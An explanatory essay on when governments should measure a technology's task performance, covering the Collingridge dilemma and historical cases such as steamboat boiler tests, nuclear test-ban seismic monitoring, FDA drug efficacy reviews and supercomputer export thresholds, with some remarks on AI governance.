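# When to study what a technology can do: early evaluation, deferred analysis and the timing of governance

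## What it means to time the study of a technology

Governments base many of their rules for technology on what a machine or product can do, such as how much pressure a boiler holds, how much soot an engine gives off, or whether an AI model can break into a computer network. Finding this out costs money. A government can pay for the work while the technology is young and no decision is urgent, or it can wait. Early results may be out of date before anyone uses them, but a government that waits may have to decide without knowing what it is regulating, or may find out only after the technology has spread so widely that it is very expensive to change.

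Task performance means how well a technology does a specified job under stated conditions. It is distinct from the technology's general power and its design. A regulator cannot tell from an engine's horsepower how quickly a loaded lorry stops on a wet road. Early evaluation means paying to measure task performance before events force a governance decision. Deferred analysis means leaving that measurement until the technology is more mature or already in use. It differs from neglect because those who defer still intend to measure. Governance planning means working out in advance which rules, institutions or agreements a technology may need.

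### Four things that can come early or late

People who say it is "too early" to deal with a technology often don't say what it is too early for. It could be too early to measure, to plan, to build institutions or to impose binding rules, and the consequences of a mistake differ a lot between them. Measuring costs money and produces results that go out of date, but it binds nobody. Planning mostly takes the time of some officials and researchers, who can throw a bad plan away. Building an institution (hiring inspectors, equipping a laboratory, giving an agency its legal powers) takes longer and is harder to undo, though the agency may turn out to be useful for a purpose its founders did not intend. Binding rules change what people may do, so they burden everyone who has to comply, and a wrong rule can stay in force after evidence has shown that it is wrong.

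Measuring a technology, setting binding rules for it and building an institution to test it are separate decisions, so an argument against one is not necessarily an argument against the others. If nobody knows enough about a technology to regulate it, that counts against binding rules, but it may well be a reason to start measuring. If any test result will be out of date within a year, that counts against measuring now, but it also makes an agency that can test quickly more useful.

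Arguments for moving early have the same limits. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which proposes a way to score how well countries have prepared for the possibility of sentient AI, holds that societies should build governance capacity now and not wait for proof that any AI system is conscious. Accepting this is not yet a reason to support a binding law on how companies treat their models. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues for early intervention by analogy with epidemics. Lockdowns and border closures work far better, and are easier to justify, before a disease has spread beyond containment, even though information is incomplete at that point. The paper suggests that something similar could hold for AI systems that spread fast and set off cascading harms. If so, that supports acting early but does little to support early evaluation, because a government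 that closes its borders in the first week is acting without waiting for measurements.

The four are linked. A rule with a numerical limit needs a measurement, and a measurement that no plan uses is mostly wasted. But these links vary from case to case, and somebody has to argue for each one. Whether to test AI models is a separate question from whether AI rules are premature, meaning that the drawbacks of adopting them now outweigh the expected benefits over starting later.

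### The Collingridge dilemma

Most discussion of timing starts from a difficulty that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The social control of technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). These two conditions tend not to hold at the same time. Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but once the need is plain, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Nordmann, 2010, *A forensics of wishing*).

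Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but the car is very hard to change. This growing difficulty of changing or restricting a technology is called entrenchment. It is partly technical because, as Croy explains, developed technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. It is also partly political. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, published in the UCLA Law Review, the environmental lawyer Edward Parson stresses the role of groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its continued use.

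The dilemma is still a common way to frame the timing of AI governance. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, restates it as a choice between acting early, which is easy but uncertain, and waiting, which makes the risks clearer but harder to deal with.

Collingridge's dilemma offers little guidance on choosing a date. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, analyse its assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Croy has a related worry about what counts as new. The car was new in 1908, but it is less clear whether the electric car was new in 1990. Forecasters could not have predicted all of the electric car's consequences, but they could surely have predicted much more than anyone could about the petrol car eighty years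 before.

Collingridge wrote about the social consequences of a technology, which are broader than its task performance. Anyone with a watch could have timed a 1908 car over a mile, but nobody could work out what a country full of cars would do to its air and its towns. So the dilemma does not rule out early evaluation, but even a good early evaluation may not answer the more important question of how a technology will affect society.

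### Collingridge's remedy

One response is to try to forecast better. According to van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, most approaches of recent decades have done this, hoping to reduce uncertainty while designs are still easy to change. Collingridge thought such efforts doomed because people choosing a path for a new technology cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. He called this deciding under ignorance, and he advised making decisions that are easy to correct. By Croy's account, Collingridge considered a decision easy to correct, or corrigible, when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the damage is small and can be repaired just as quickly and cheaply. He regarded two other rules as equivalent: choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. (Economists call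 the value of keeping a choice open its option value.) He conceded that following these rules is usually expensive.

Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, notes that people remember Collingridge better for the dilemma than for his aim of governing despite it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe what later writers on responsible innovation left out, much of it practical. Collingridge named features that make a technology hard to reverse: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. When the cost of correcting a mistake was unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. For the same reason, he preferred many small production units to a few very large ones, even at some loss of economies of scale.

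Two of the neglected themes bear directly on measurement. The first is the "hedging circle", Collingridge's term for a trap he saw in energy planning. Planners assume generous growth in demand as a precaution and build supply to match. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, so checking the forecast against the outcome would not expose the error. The second is the dogmatism of experts. Genus and Stirling describe the "Kehoe" problem, named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings came to set an erroneous limit for safe exposure. An early measurement from a single dominant source can also entrench a mistake.

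Later work has defined correctability more precisely. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, calls a technology reversible only if a society can stop developing and deploying it and can also undo its undesirable outcomes. A country may meet the first condition but not the second, since it still has radioactive waste after it stops building reactors. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, describes what an organisation needs to correct its use of AI: a way to record evidence of a problem, access to somebody with authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and the practical power to carry out that response.

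Croy raises the most serious objection to the remedy. Correctability costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires knowing how frequent and how severe mistakes are likely to be. Nobody can know that if prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge believed. Collingridge answered that one can judge flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. Croy replies that people develop technologies to get benefits that exceed the costs, not to get flexibility, and that speed sometimes matters more than the ability to turn back, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy would settle for including some correctable options among the alternatives under development.

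Croy seems right that deciding how much to spend on correctability requires some forecast. But ranking two designs by how easily each could be reversed requires much less forecasting, and that ranking is often what a government needs. A harder limit to get around, which Genus and Stirling point out, is that Collingridge's preference for small, reversible steps fits poorly with problems such as climate change, which seem to call for urgent, large-scale change.

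Measurement is still necessary, because people find mistakes quickly and cheaply only if they look for them with a suitable instrument. But the schedule shifts from one large study before the decision towards repeated checks after it. Nordmann criticises the search for a "right moment" to influence a technology because it requires knowing remote outcomes in the present, and notes that Collingridge himself envisaged a kind of ongoing control.

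### How much early ignorance varies

Parson disputes the dilemma's assumption that the dangers of a new technology must be poorly understood. A new technology often does harm through familiar mechanisms, such as smoke from burning fuel or waste from a factory, and chemists and engineers can predict a good deal about these without fully understanding the technology. Parson therefore asks of each risk whether people know enough about its causes to choose a response, and whether they have the technical competence, administration, legal authority and political support to carry it out. Parson identifies three kinds of risk that societies have managed fairly well and three that they have managed badly, drawing on some forty years of mainly environmental and safety regulation.

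| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed well: new technology, familiar mechanism of harm | Good | Ordinary regulation works, often after a lag | Combustion pollutants, production wastes |
| Managed well: complex systems with built-in precaution | Weak, because severe failures are rare and have tangled causes | Strong: few or standardised facilities, competent operators, backup systems | Civil aviation, nuclear power |
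| Managed well, perhaps: extreme risks from scientific research | Very weak | Very strong, through funding conditions and moratoria | Early recombinant DNA work, particle colliders |
| Managed badly: newly identified mechanism of harm | Disputed at first | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | Smog, ozone depletion, acid rain |
| Managed badly: risks that depend on how people respond | Weak until people have adapted to the technology | Weak, because use is dispersed | Smartphones, climate engineering |
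| Managed badly: weakly defined technologies | Weak, because one name covers many mechanisms | Rules miss their target or are easy to evade | Synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI |

Nuclear power is the surprising entry, since Collingridge saw it as the clearest case of the dilemma. Parson defends its placing by comparing death tolls. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is projected to cause no radiation deaths. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon after the accident and is projected to cause about 4,000 later cancer deaths. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Nobody could calculate the chance of a meltdown well, but there were few plants and almost everyone accepted that they needed strict safety measures, so strong control made up for the limited knowledge. Parson cautions that a few decades may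 be too short to judge rare catastrophes, that nuclear waste remains unsolved in several countries, and that the research cases might have been lucky.

The kinds of risk differ in what early evaluation can find. When the mechanism is familiar, testers know what to look for and can, for example, sample a prototype's exhaust. When it is unfamiliar, they can do everything right and still miss the harm. No test of how well chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled a refrigerator would have revealed that they destroy ozone in the stratosphere. When the risk depends on how people respond, a correct measurement can support a wrong forecast. For example, Parson notes that when cars use less fuel per mile, driving gets cheaper and people drive more, which can undo up to a third of the saving.

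Measuring task performance might directly ease only one of these problems, weak definition. A regulator who asks how well a particular system does a particular job no longer has to treat "AI" as one thing. *Architecture Without an Architect?* reviews a book by Matthijs Maas that moves in this direction by proposing to focus on AI capabilities.

The classification works best in hindsight, as Parson's examples show. When CFCs were first used in refrigerators they looked safe, and nobody could have classed them as a "newly identified mechanism" of harm until chemists had identified it. Perhaps for this reason, Parson does not rely on better classification alone, and recommends controls that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn. This is close to Collingridge's remedy, but Parson goes further, accepting that governments may sometimes have to over-control a technology, or restrict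 research itself, before they know the right terms. Parson's example is gene-editing kits, which sell for about $200 and look almost impossible to control once distributed.

### Knowledge of the means of control

The knowledge discussed so far has mostly been about the technology itself. A government also needs to know about the means of controlling it, such as the detectors, inspections, filters or safety procedures that put a rule into effect. Croy gives the example of the car in 1908, when people did not foresee that air pollution would be a concern and had no means of monitoring it. An official who correctly predicted smog would still have had no instrument for enforcing a limit.

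A government cannot learn how well its means of controlling a technology work by studying the technology itself. A detector misses some of what it should catch and raises some false alarms, and an inspector can visit only so many sites. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* gives the example of a flaw in an automated stock-trading tool that many firms use. Even a regulator that fully understood the flaw would not know from this whether oversight works across all those firms. The paper suggests that human reviewers may be ineffective at that scale, and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its own shortcomings and risks.

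The two kinds of knowledge can also arrive at different times, which gives a government more choices than evaluating now or waiting. Parson describes how long arguments over the feasibility of pollution control clarified the technical questions while innovators demonstrated better control methods, which made strict rules easier to defend years after the hazard was familiar. The order can also be reversed. A method for sampling exhaust may still be useful when the engine it was first tried on is obsolete, and in that case a government could sensibly pay to develop the method early and measure the engines later.

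## What past controls needed to know about performance

Steamboats, nuclear weapons tests and prescription drugs all came under rules that depend on a measurement, and it is well documented who made each measurement and what governments did with it. These cases are useful for testing the common belief that governments have controlled technologies by knowing how well they perform specific tasks.

The belief is about half right. All three sets of rules ended up depending on a performance test. But Congress passed the drug rule before most of the measuring was done, while officials had useful measurements of steamboats and nuclear tests for years before they acted on them. These cases also favour the belief, because governments have controlled other technologies without measuring task performance directly or with very little performance data. Supercomputer export controls relied on a proxy,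 something easier to measure that stands in for task performance. The 1899 declaration on balloons and the early limits on recombinant DNA research were adopted with very little performance data.

| What people measured | Who paid | When | Rule that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why steam boilers explode | US Treasury | 1831–1836 | Steamboat act of 1838, which set no test; parts of the 1852 act |
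| How much pressure each boiler holds | Federal government | Yearly from 1852 | Steamboat act of 1852 |
| How well seismometers detect, identify and size underground nuclear explosions | US Defense Department | From 1959 | 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, signed in 1974 |
| Whether a new drug does what its label claims | The drug's developer | Before sale, from 1962 | Drug amendments of 1962 |
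| Whether drugs already on sale do what their labels claim | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 1966–1969, with some decisions still open in 2026 | Drug amendments of 1962 |

### Why boilers exploded

In 1824 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour, and the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines. The proposal died because the session was nearly over and because, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, members had virtually no information about engines and boilers. After another explosion killed at least 40 people near Memphis in 1830, the House told the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury funded the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts that already wanted to study the problem. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research (Langlois,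 Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*).

Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, led the experiments from 1831. The team watched water and steam through a glass window in a small boiler and blew up other boilers in a quarry outside the city. The Franklin Institute published its report to the Treasury in 1836.

The experiments refuted several popular theories. Many people believed that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded, but the team showed that the water did not break down. Others thought that water injected into a boiler full of very hot, dry steam would flash into vapour at enormous pressure, but the more water the team injected, the further the pressure fell. The team also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

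The finding about gradual pressure was probably the most useful for regulation, since it pointed to ordinary weakness in the boiler rather than a freak event inside it. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes practical men who took the same view, reasoning that a boiler explodes when the steam pressure exceeds what its iron can hold, so the remedy was stronger boilers and competent engineers.

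### Two steamboat laws

Congress passed the first federal steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The institute's findings, by then two years old, had some influence on the law, which required inspectors to examine each boiler twice a year but gave them no criteria for passing or failing it. Their only income was the $5 the boat's owner paid for each inspection, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Langlois and colleagues add that even a thorough visual inspection was essentially useless without a pressure test.

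A suitable test, the hydrostatic test, already existed. An inspector fills the boiler with cold water and raises the pressure above its working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks instead of exploding as it would under steam. The French authorities used such tests, and a committee of scientists and engineers in Philadelphia recommended them in 1824, seven years before Bache's experiments began. Congress therefore had other reasons for leaving a test out. Bernhardt, drawing on the historian Louis Hunter, attributes the slow progress of legislation to inertia, reluctance to interfere with business, and continuing disagreement among experts.

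The act that the U.S. Congress passed in August 1852 required inspectors to apply the test to the boilers of every passenger steamer before first use and once a year afterwards. The standard was a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron plate at least a quarter of an inch thick, which was allowed to work at up to 110 pounds per square inch (psi). Inspectors rated every other high-pressure boiler by comparing its strength with this one. The test pressure had to be one and a half times the working pressure, so a boiler rated at 80 psi had to hold 120 psi of cold water. The act capped the test pressure at 165 psi, which limited the working pressure to 110 psi. Low-pressure boilers could work at three-quarters of the pressure they had withstood in the test.

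Much else changed at the same time. The government took over the cost of inspection from the owners. Engineers and pilots needed licences, and manufacturers had to stamp boiler iron with its quality. Crews had to keep the water a set height above the flues, the pipes that carried hot gas through the boiler.

Campbell (1852) wrote in *The New Steamboat Law at the West*, a letter to *Scientific American* that November, that there had been no pressure limit before and that crews hung extra weights on the safety valves rather than lose a race. Campbell expected many of the fastest boats to become much slower. But enforcement seems to have been less strict than the text of the act. According to Bernhardt, boats on the western rivers usually ran at 175 to 200 psi, and inspectors were satisfied if they could hold them to 170.

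### Whether the 1852 act made boats safer

Langlois and colleagues estimated the effect of both acts from yearly data on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. In their main model, the logarithm of explosions per million person-miles depends on time, the average age of the fleet, how many people the boats carried for their size, and whether the year came after the 1852 act.

The 1838 act never had a statistically significant effect. The 1852 act's coefficient for explosions per person-mile was -1.049, which means roughly 65% fewer explosions than the other variables would predict, since e^(-1.049) is about 0.35. The coefficient for deaths was -1.755, or about 83% fewer.

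But boats were already becoming much safer. Explosions fell from about 0.08 per million person-miles in 1825 to about 0.008 in 1852. Congress was responding to individual disasters and could not have known that the rate was falling, because nobody had estimates of passenger traffic on the rivers until economic historians constructed them in the 1970s.

Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier relationship forwards to estimate what would have happened without the act. For 1853, the projected rate was 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles, while the actual rate was 0.0022. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with a projected rate of 0.0037 and an actual rate of 0.0022. These figures suggest that the act partly sped up the boats' progress towards a level of safety they were already approaching.

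The timing is some evidence that the act was the cause. When the researchers moved the break to 1848 or 1850, the effect was not significant, and when they moved it to 1854 or 1856, it was significant but smaller. They credit the hydrostatic tests in particular, but the model cannot isolate the tests' effect because a single variable covers everything that changed after 1852, including the licences and the stamped iron. Several improvements had also spread in the years just before the act, including the "doctor pump", which kept feeding water to the boilers while a boat stood at a dock, where most explosions happened.

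Langlois and colleagues also suggest that federal research, and the spread of its results, may have done more for safety than federal regulation. This could be true, but no variable in their model measures research, so the model can't separate its effect from those of other gradual improvements. The timing also fits the idea poorly. The institute's report had a separate print run of 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. It reached a wider public in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long abstracts of the old one. A sudden improvement after that should have appeared as a break around 1850, but the model shows no significant one. The findings may have spread more slowly, however.

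One device that came directly out of the research did badly. Bache thought heat was a better warning of danger than pressure, and studied metal alloys that melt at a known temperature. The inventor Cadwallader Evans built a "safety guard" around such an alloy to alert the engineer when a boiler grew too hot. The 1852 act required fusible alloys on high-pressure boilers, and the Treasury promoted Evans's guard so hard that hundreds of boats carried it by 1855. Bernhardt finds that it apparently did not work well. Engineers called it "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery, and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s. The Treasury's research did produce sound knowledge of why boilers explode, but the test that may have done most of the good was an older and cruder French one.

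### Detecting a nuclear test and identifying it

To control nuclear testing, governments needed to know how well their monitoring instruments worked, much more than how well the bombs worked. Monitoring an underground test means first detecting it, by picking its signal out of the constant background shaking of the ground, and then identifying it, by telling that signal apart from an earthquake's. Analysts may be unable to identify a small explosion even when a network detects it clearly.

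In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether they could monitor a ban on all nuclear tests. They had seismic measurements from only one underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT). They still agreed that a workable control system was technically feasible. That October the United States held a new series of tests. Five of its underground explosions produced significant seismic signals, and American seismologists concluded from them that small tests were considerably harder to detect and identify than the Geneva experts had thought.

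*Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes how the two sides met again in late 1959 to discuss the new data. The American scientists fitted the measurements with the formula M = 3.65 + log Y, where M is the seismic magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes and preferred M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. For a 1-kiloton test, the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. The difference shrinks as the yield increases, and the formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, so the dispute was mainly about small explosions.

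A difference of half a unit of magnitude matters because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The Geneva experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The American scientists now put the number at 25,000, while the Soviet scientists first put it at 7,400 and finally at 3,000. A higher number meant that analysts would have to rule out more earthquakes and might have to request on-site inspections more often.

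The delegations also argued about the instruments and the theory. American physicists presented calculations that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. A Soviet scientist replied that a cavity might strengthen the signal. The data were thin enough to support both readings, and Barth found that every scientist's position matched their nationality. Yet the American delegates disagreed about whether a test ban was desirable, and the physicist Hans Bethe, who defended the cavity theory, was an outspoken supporter of arms control. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and thought the American scientists were genuinely worried about the limits of detection.

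The experts reached their 1958 agreement on the basis of a single measurement, and new measurements later ended it. The agreement had looked firm mostly because the experts had so little data to disagree about.

### Vela Uniform and the 1963 treaty

The United States responded by paying for better seismology. In September 1959, after a report by an advisory group, the Berkner panel, the Defense Department started a research programme called Vela. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the programme was meant to lower the detection threshold, find reliable criteria for identification, and develop techniques for inspecting suspicious sites.

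Vela Uniform, the part concerned with underground explosions, began as a $10 million effort in one fiscal year and was spending at a rate of about $66 million in the next, which made it the largest earth-science project in the country (Bates 1961, *Vela Uniform*). The money paid for basic research, new instruments, prototype stations and experimental explosions, with the aim of a marked improvement within two years. Bates listed telling earthquakes from explosions at great distances as one of the problems still unsolved.

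The work continued beyond two years. The National Research Council counts $202 million spent on seismology before 1970, much of it on building and running large arrays of instruments. From 1971 to 1987, the Defense Department's research agency spent between $8 million and $20 million a year. Finding out how well the monitoring worked was a continuing expense because each new treaty proposal required the monitoring to do more.

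Diplomats agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, while the research was still under way. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Barth attributes the omission to the unresolved dispute of 1959, and the treaty itself to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which pushed both governments to make a serious effort. Both governments accepted a ban only where they trusted detection, and they continued testing underground. Of the three cases, a lack of performance knowledge most clearly shaped the rule in this one.

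### How the limit came to be 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The American side raised this to 150 overnight because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Experts thought that stations outside the Soviet Union could readily monitor any of the three levels, so the limits of seismic monitoring did not determine the choice. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was most likely chosen because it would do the least harm to the American weapons programme.

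The later argument was about how accurately seismologists could measure the size of a Soviet test. In 1974 they claimed an uncertainty of a "factor of 2", which means that if a test is really 150 kilotons, 95% of measurements will fall between 75 and 300. Some of this error was random, and combining independent methods reduces random error. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z), so two methods with a factor of 2 reduce it to 1.6, and three reduce it to 1.5.

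The rest of the error was systematic. Hot rock deep under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, and the Soviet site in Kazakhstan had no such rock. A formula based on Nevada tests therefore made Soviet explosions look too large. American scientists had known this since the 1960s. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. In 1977 a review panel accepted that Soviet readings needed a correction, but to be safe it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. van der Vink and Paine blame this decision for the repeated American accusations, between 1981 and 1990, that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

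Officials also misdescribed the random error. Witnesses for the Defense Department told Congress that a Soviet test they measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or more, so a government that wanted to cheat could not count on the error to hide a test that large.

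Ratifying the treaty would have produced better data, because its protocol then required both countries to exchange the yields of some past tests. Seismologists could have used those yields to calibrate their formulas for the Soviet sites. But the United States delayed ratification, partly because several senators doubted the measurements. The exchange did not take place until 1988, so the delay prolonged the uncertainty that had concerned the senators.

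President Reagan's administration wanted to replace seismology with CORRTEX, a system that uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismology. In a joint experiment in Nevada the same year, CORRTEX measured an American test at about 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured the same test at 140 kilotons.

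van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle to stricter limits was the unwillingness of several American administrations to stop testing, and that verification was mostly a pretext. They are not neutral, since they openly criticise the continued testing, but they have good evidence. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered a factor of 2 adequate for checking compliance, and the Reagan administration used the same figure to argue that the treaty was impossible to verify. CORRTEX works only with advance preparation at a known site, so it could not have caught secret tests under a complete ban. A former defence official said in 1988 that some people in the government regarded such limitations as virtues. And when the Soviet Union stopped testing for 19 months from August 1985 and offered to make this permanent if the United States joined, the Reagan administration declined.

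Their argument is weaker for the years before 1963, when experts really did not know how to identify small explosions. After that, better seismology made a limit on underground tests easier to check, but had little influence on the level of the limit or on when the Senate approved it, in September 1990. By then the two countries had set off roughly 500 more underground explosions under a treaty that neither had ratified.

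### Drugs that had to work

American law made performance a condition of sale for prescription drugs. Under the 1938 law, a company had to show only that a new drug was safe. The federal district court in Delaware explained in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970) that the government could suspend an approval because a drug had proved unsafe, but not because it had no effect. In 1962 Congress also required "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its label claims under the conditions of use stated there.

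This is very close to a definition of task performance. The developer has to prove the effect for each stated use, so good evidence that a drug lowers fever does not allow anyone to sell it as a cure for infection. The developer also has to pay for the proof and produce it before the first sale. Of all the rules considered here, this one best fits the belief that control depends on knowing how well a technology does a specific job.

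Yet Congress did not know how many of the drugs already on sale would pass. The 1962 law applied to them too, so the FDA had to review more than 3,400 drugs that it had approved for safety alone. The review also covered an even larger number of identical or similar products that companies had marketed without any approval.

The FDA paid the National Research Council under contract to carry out the initial evaluation. The Council did the work between 1966 and 1969 and published its final report as *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969). The National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study* (2013) describes the method. Thirty panels, with 180 specialists in total, judged each claim for each drug separately. They used the manufacturers' submissions, further evidence they requested from the manufacturers, the FDA's own files, and medical literature that panel members supplied. They ran no trials of their own,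 so a poor result could mean that a drug did not work or that nobody had tested it properly.

The workload was heavy. Two panels, for example, had about 300 heart and circulation products to assess, according to *Cardiovascular Drugs*, a 1970 editorial in *Circulation*. The drugs under review made up 80% of the medicines Americans used, according to Mintz (1969) in *FDA and Panalba*, and manufacturers could not provide substantial evidence for one or more of their claims for a significant proportion of these drugs.

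FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* reproduces an FDA summary that lists more than 16,000 separate uses across about 3,400 products. By 1984 the agency had found about 2,225 of the products effective for at least one use. Wikipedia's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation* gives the same number of effective products out of a total of 3,443, with 1,051 (about 31%) not effective and 167 still pending. The share of uses that failed was probably higher, because a drug with five stated uses counted as effective if the evidence supported just one of them.

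The panels took about three years, but acting on their findings has taken far longer. Before the FDA can withdraw an older drug for lack of evidence, it must offer the manufacturer the chance to request a hearing and must resolve any request. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* records a final decision on a group of hormone combinations on 27 May 2026, sixty years after the review began.

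The difference in speed is probably due largely to who benefits from delay. A company waiting to launch a new drug loses sales every month that its evidence is incomplete, whereas a company whose drug is already in pharmacies keeps selling until the regulator finishes. The FDA still lists five proceedings as open, including one on amphetamines, and its policy lets the drugs concerned stay on the market in the meantime.

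## Naming the decision and the tasks it depends on

Under the 1962 drug law, the FDA knew which tasks to test because each manufacturer had already listed them on the label. Few technologies come with such a list. People use the same fast computer to forecast the weather, design cars or simulate a nuclear explosion. A government that wants to control such computers has to decide which of these uses matter before it can sensibly measure anything.

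The first step is to write down the decision someone has to make, the tasks that bear on it, how well the technology must perform for each task, who could make use of that performance, and whether any control could work at that level. The decision has to be specific enough to help someone choose which tests to run. "Are supercomputers dangerous?" is too broad for that. A better question is "Above what speed should a company need a licence to sell a computer to a civilian buyer in China?", because the answer is a number that depends on what the buyer could do with a machine just above or just below it.

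Making this list takes less work than testing, and it can show that some testing is pointless. If no control could be effective at the speed a task needs, measuring the task more precisely won't help anyone set that control, though it may help with another decision, such as how to prepare defences. For example, the researchers who advised the US government on supercomputer export controls in the 1990s set out their reasoning in nearly this form, and auditors later documented which entry the government had left blank.

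### What a threshold has to satisfy

American companies began selling supercomputers in the 1970s, and in 1984 the United States agreed with Japan, the other main producer, to coordinate sales to third countries. Sales were fairly easy to control at first. Johnston (1998) writes in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that the early machines were large, few were built, and buyers needed the manufacturer's help long after the sale, so a weapons laboratory could hardly acquire and run one in secret. From the late 1980s, engineers found other ways to reach the same speeds, and control became harder.

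The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a review from Stanford University, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995). A follow-up study from Stanford, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), lists three premises that must all be true if the controls are to be effective:

- There are problems of great national security importance that people cannot solve, or can solve only very badly, without high-performance computers.
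- There are countries of concern with the scientific and military means to pursue these or similar problems.
- The computers have features that make effective control possible.

Together these premises limit where a government can put a threshold, the measured level at which a rule begins to apply. Suppose officials can keep track only of machines faster than some speed *c*, and that a dangerous task needs a machine of speed *m*. A threshold *T* that protects against the task has to satisfy

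*c* ≤ *T* ≤ *m*

If *T* is below *c*, exporters apply for licences to sell machines that a determined buyer can get anyway. If *T* is above *m*, a weapons laboratory can buy a machine that is fast enough without anyone reviewing the sale. When there are several tasks, the upper limit on *T* is the lowest *m* above *c*.

The premise about countries of concern determines which tasks matter in setting the threshold. If a country lacks the data or the scientists to simulate a warhead, a faster computer does little for its warhead programme, so that task is no reason to keep the threshold low for sales there. The right threshold can therefore differ between countries even though the machines and the physics are the same.

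The formula also shows how such a control stops working. As fast machines become smaller, cheaper and more common, *c* rises, while the speed a given task needs stays roughly the same, or falls if programmers find better methods. Once *c* passes *m*, no threshold can prevent that task.

### How much speed each task needs

The controls measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A computer rated at 7,000 MTOPS can in theory carry out seven billion operations a second. The rating was only a proxy for task performance. The General Accounting Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, points out in *Export Controls* (1998) that it indicates a machine's raw speed but not its performance on a given application.

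Connecting the proxy to tasks required finding out what computing speeds military work needed. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the Congressional Research Service, collected these figures from the two Stanford studies.

| Computer speed (MTOPS) | Military applications |
|---|---|
| 4,000–6,000 | Design of a strike aircraft; sensors that find submarines without using sound; advanced synthetic aperture radar, which builds detailed images from a moving platform |
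| 8,000–9,000 | Modelling the sea floor in shallow water for submarine design; some radar imaging; infrared search and tracking from ships |
| 10,457–21,125 | Simulating nuclear blasts |
| 15,500–17,500 | Modelling turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions |
| 20,000–22,000 | Weather forecasting; effects of blasts on underground structures; advanced aircraft design |
| 21,125 and above | Submarine design; acoustics in shallow water |
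| 24,000 and above | Developing templates for automatic target recognition |
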